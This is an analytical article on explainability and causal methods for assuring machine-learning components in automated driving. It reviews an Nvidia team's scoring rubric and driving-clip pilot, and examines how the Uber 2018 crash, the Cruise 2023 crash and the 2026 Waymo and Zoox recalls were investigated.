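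AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues published at the University of York in 2021, is non-binding guidance on assuring machine-learning components, covering six stages from defining the component's scope to monitoring it in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning is also non-binding. It distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for the people operating the system, and advises applicants to record the data they would need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

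### Nineteen criteria and six methods

Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work for Nvidia, derived 19 criteria from ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS and ISO 26262. The criteria cover seven stages: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, runtime monitoring and incident investigation. One criterion for hazard identification is that the method's output contains a directed path of causes from an input condition to hazardous behaviour.

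They then scored six methods by the type of output each produces. A method gets 2 points for a criterion if that type of output can satisfy it, 1 if it can do so partly, and 0 if it cannot. SHAP gets 0 for the causal path because it returns a ranked list of features, which doesn't show how causes lead to effects even if the ranking is accurate. A structural causal model gets 2 because it consists of a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a rule for how each variable depends on its causes.

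| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanations | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage they compared the better of the two causal methods, which are the first two in the table, with the best of the other four:

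gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / maximum score

The paper calls causal methods necessary in stages where the gap between their score and that of the best alternative is at least 30%. Three stages meet this threshold. In hazard identification, structural causal models score 8 out of 8 and counterfactual explanations, the best alternative, score 3, a gap of 62.5%. Incident investigation and data management each have a gap of 50%. In the other four stages, causal methods do no better than the best alternative.

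This conflicts with common practice. SHAP was the most frequent method in a survey of 84 papers on explaining self-driving systems. Priyadershi and colleagues found no structural causal models at any stage in that survey or in a second one.

### How much the scores prove

The three verdicts depend on what the standards mean by "causal". Priyadershi and colleagues use Pearl's sense, which requires that a method can be used to answer questions about interventions, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. An engineer could reasonably read the same clauses as requiring a well-supported account of how a failure came about. The clauses also apply to the safety analysis as a whole rather than to each tool used in it, so an engineer could take a possible cause from SHAP's list, test it by intervention and establish the causal link herself.

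Several criteria also go beyond the text of the standards. One requires the method to control for confounding, meaning that it must not mistake a common cause for an effect. Priyadershi and colleagues derived this criterion by generalising an advantage that ISO/PAS 8800 lists for Bayesian networks. Structural causal models are closely related to Bayesian networks, so it is unsurprising that these models satisfy the criterion.

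To check their three verdicts, Priyadershi and colleagues lowered individual scores by one step, and no verdict changed. This check is limited because a different reading of "causal" would change several scores at once. They also did all the scoring themselves, but they plan to have two or three outside raters repeat it and have committed to downgrading any verdict the raters dispute.

The most serious limitation, which they state clearly, is that the scores don't depend on whether the output is correct. A causal graph with every arrow wrong would still get the full score for containing a causal path.

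### The pilot on driving clips

In their pilot, the researchers degraded 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways at several levels of severity, producing 39 altered versions of each clip. They ran all of them through an Nvidia vision-language-action (VLA) driving model and recorded how far its planned path moved. They knew the correct diagnosis because they had added the degradation themselves.

They applied SHAP not to the VLA itself but to a separate model that predicted the path's deviation from features such as the severity of the degradation and the shape of the path. That model explained only about 12% of the variation in deviation in new clips. In "silent failures", where the path's endpoint moved by more than a metre but the VLA's written reasons stayed the same, SHAP ranked the true degradation among the five most important features in 52.9% of the matched cases. How this compares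 with chance depends on how many features were ranked. If there were ten, a random ranking would put the true degradation in the top five 50% of the time.

Two search algorithms, PC and GES, built the causal graph. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link when a statistical test finds no dependence between the two, either directly or after allowing for other variables. A higher test threshold, α, makes the test less strict about which links it keeps, so more remain. PC then works out the direction of the remaining links where it can. GES adds and removes arrows to improve the graph's fit to the data. The table shows which degradations each approach connected to a change in the path.

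| Degradation | Before-and-after comparison | Graph, α = 0.01 | Graph, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, darkness, random noise | Found | Found | Found |
| Fog | Found | Missed | Found |
| Motion blur, rain, blocked sensor | Found | Missed | Missed |

At the stricter threshold, the graph missed four of the seven degradations that a plain comparison of clean and altered clips revealed. It still missed three when α was raised to 0.10.

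In one silent failure, the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed and the researchers had changed the brightness. SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The causal graph had access to a record of the true degradation, but it detected the anomaly at a later variable, which was a symptom rather than the cause. The researchers also trained a model to name the degradation from its downstream effects. It was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common answer (30.8%).

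Nvidia employs the researchers and made both the dataset and the tested model, which is a real conflict of interest. But neither the model nor the method that the rubric favours looks good in these results, so the self-scoring is a bigger concern than who employs the researchers.

### Experiments and fitted graphs

The before-and-after comparison by Priyadershi and colleagues is a controlled experiment, although they describe it as a correlational screen. They altered each clip themselves and kept everything else in it the same, so the difference they measured is the effect of an intervention. Their rubric has no column for such experiments, even though one would meet two of its criteria, a measured effect and protection against confounding. The pilot therefore supports their case for causal evidence, but not the high marks they give to graphs fitted to data.

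They attribute the missing links to small effects and to data columns that are at least 92% zeros, because each degradation is absent from most rows. The way they pooled the clips probably contributed too. Only one row in 40 is a clean clip, so the rain column mostly compares rain with other degradations. Suppose that adding rain moves the path by 10 metres and that the other rows also deviate by 10 metres on average. Rain and deviation are then uncorrelated in the pooled table, and PC could delete the link even though adding rain moves the path by 10 metres in every clip.

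The missing rain link could mislead a safety team into looking for more rainy training clips or concluding that rain is harmless. Priyadershi and colleagues say the graph's sparsity could reveal gaps in the data, but they warn that it may have other causes.

However, the experiment's criterion is easy to meet. If the researchers measured deviation from the path for the clean clip, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj did in their earlier study of the same kind of data, any degradation that moved the path at all would count as found. Repeated runs on the clean clips would provide a baseline. Like other interventions, the experiment is also limited to the changes someone thought to make, and artificial fog may not affect a network as real fog does. Fitted graphs are more useful when engineers have years of fleet records and cannot repeat the drives. Engineers can treat the arrows as possible causal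 links and test the important ones by experiment.

### Uber, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) a summary of the car's logs and, at their request, a playback of the sensor recordings. The investigators used both to build the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, shown here in shortened form.

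| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
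| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected the woman nearly six seconds before the impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when it predicted where she would go. It also treated any object labelled "other" as stationary. When it recognised an imminent collision, it held back its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber had added for fear of false alarms. The investigators could trace this sequence from logs and a description of the design. Their report on the automation mentions no explanation method, though Uber's engineers may have used one.

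The logs do not show what made the labels change. According to the NTSB, the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and its design did not consider jaywalkers. This resembles the invented detector, but the evidence supports only part of the NTSB's explanation. According to the same report, the software could use observed speed to predict the path of a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, as long as it kept detecting the person as a pedestrian. The failure to consider jaywalkers therefore explains the poor path predictions better than it explains the labels. Uber could have investigated the labels by rerunning the recorded data through the same software, once with a crosswalk added to the map and once with the bicycle removed from the sensor data.

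Uber reran the recording, but with its September 2018 software. It told the NTSB that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and begun to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. This is useful evidence that the newer software handles this case, but it cannot show which change produced the improvement. The new version kept an object's history when its label changed, no longer delayed emergency braking, and included other changes. The evidence is also limited because Uber ran the simulation and reported the result itself.

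The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Even a perfect explanation of the classifier's labels would not have revealed these failures. It could have helped an engineer repair the classifier, but the company would still have needed to change how it managed a system it expected to have limitations.

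### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise commissioned a root-cause analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and published a redacted version. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's findings with those of a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into one timeline.

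The vehicle had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. About 4.8 seconds before it hit her, its predictions for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for a possible collision. It dropped her track 2 seconds before the impact and then classified her only intermittently. When she entered the vehicle's lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, immediate braking would have avoided contact. Instead, the vehicle sped up slightly, then slowed by only 0.5 mph before hitting her at 18.6 mph.

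The vehicle's collision system then wrongly recorded a side impact, partly because the vehicle's body blocked the lidar's view of the area where she was. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the vehicle began to pull over. Exponent found that a mapping error contributed to this movement. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The vehicle stopped again because one of its wheels was slipping, which it treated as a fault in its own motion.

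Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman concludes that engineers have to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects, and the timeline shows several such insufficiencies. The software did not anticipate that one road user might hit another, it lost track of a pedestrian who had just been hit a short distance away, and it was ready to move again before anyone had checked what it had struck. Stopping and waiting for a remote operator would probably have prevented the dragging even if perception had failed in the same way, but an engineer who investigated only why the classifier lost her would miss that fix.

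The entries in Koopman's timeline come from recorded tracks, video, vehicle motion and calculations of braking distance, not from explanations of a network's output. The public version of Exponent's analysis is redacted, so we can't infer from this what Exponent's or Cruise's engineers did. The records don't establish why the network stopped recognising the pedestrian, but an intervention could help answer that question. Possible causes include her posture after the first impact, the car beside her and the darkness. Engineers could vary these one at a time in a simulation that reproduced the original loss of tracking.

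Quinn Emanuel's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, drew on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 people. It examined what Cruise had disclosed to regulators and left the assessment of the vehicles' safety to others. A complete account of such an accident needs evidence about both the vehicle and the company's response, because that response also affects whether other people learn from the failure.

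### The 2026 recalls

Manufacturers that recall vehicles in the United States must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describing the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Three filings from 2026 concern robotaxis that misjudged a scene. None mentions an explanation method, but a four-page recall report would not normally describe the engineers' tools.

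The clearest diagnosis concerns an empty Waymo vehicle that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. It had therefore perceived the possible hazard, and the fault lay in its response. A heatmap of the water detector would have added little to this diagnosis. On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This reduced the risk while the company worked on a permanent repair, which was still unfinished when it filed the report in May.

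Waymo's next recall, of 3,871 vehicles, is harder to interpret. It followed at least 13 events in which vehicles entered freeway construction zones. In six, in Phoenix in April, vehicles drove past ramp closure signs. In the other seven, all on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, vehicles drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to the vehicles giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

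An engineer would want to separate those two causes, because perception needs repair if the vehicle failed to recognise the zone, whereas the planner needs repair if the vehicle recognised the zone but entered anyway to avoid something else. The 13 events look alike from outside but may have different causes. Engineers could determine the cause of many of them by checking the logs for whether the software had registered a construction zone before the vehicle entered it. Waymo stopped freeway driving in May until it could identify the root causes, so it may well have separated them internally. The first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, and the amended version of 2 July both contain the same "and/or", although all the driverless vehicles had the new software by the time of the amendment.

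The update addresses both possible causes. It improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the vehicle when it detects that it may be inside one. Combining these changes makes sense when the danger is urgent. But if the events stop, engineers will not know which cause was responsible, as was the case with Uber's new software. To find out, they could replay the recorded events with each change switched on separately.

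On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which again leaves open whether detection or response failed. Between 22 June and 8 July, Zoox investigated the root cause and searched its records for similar events, but found no others. The report's chronology does not state the root cause.

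The search could find a similar event only if the vehicle had recorded something that identified it as similar, and it might not have done so if the software failed to detect the smoke. Zoox released an update on 15 July to improve the detection of heavy smoke and the response to it. To support a claim that the update works, the company would need results from tests that were not used to develop it, covering smoke of different densities at scenes with and without traffic cones.
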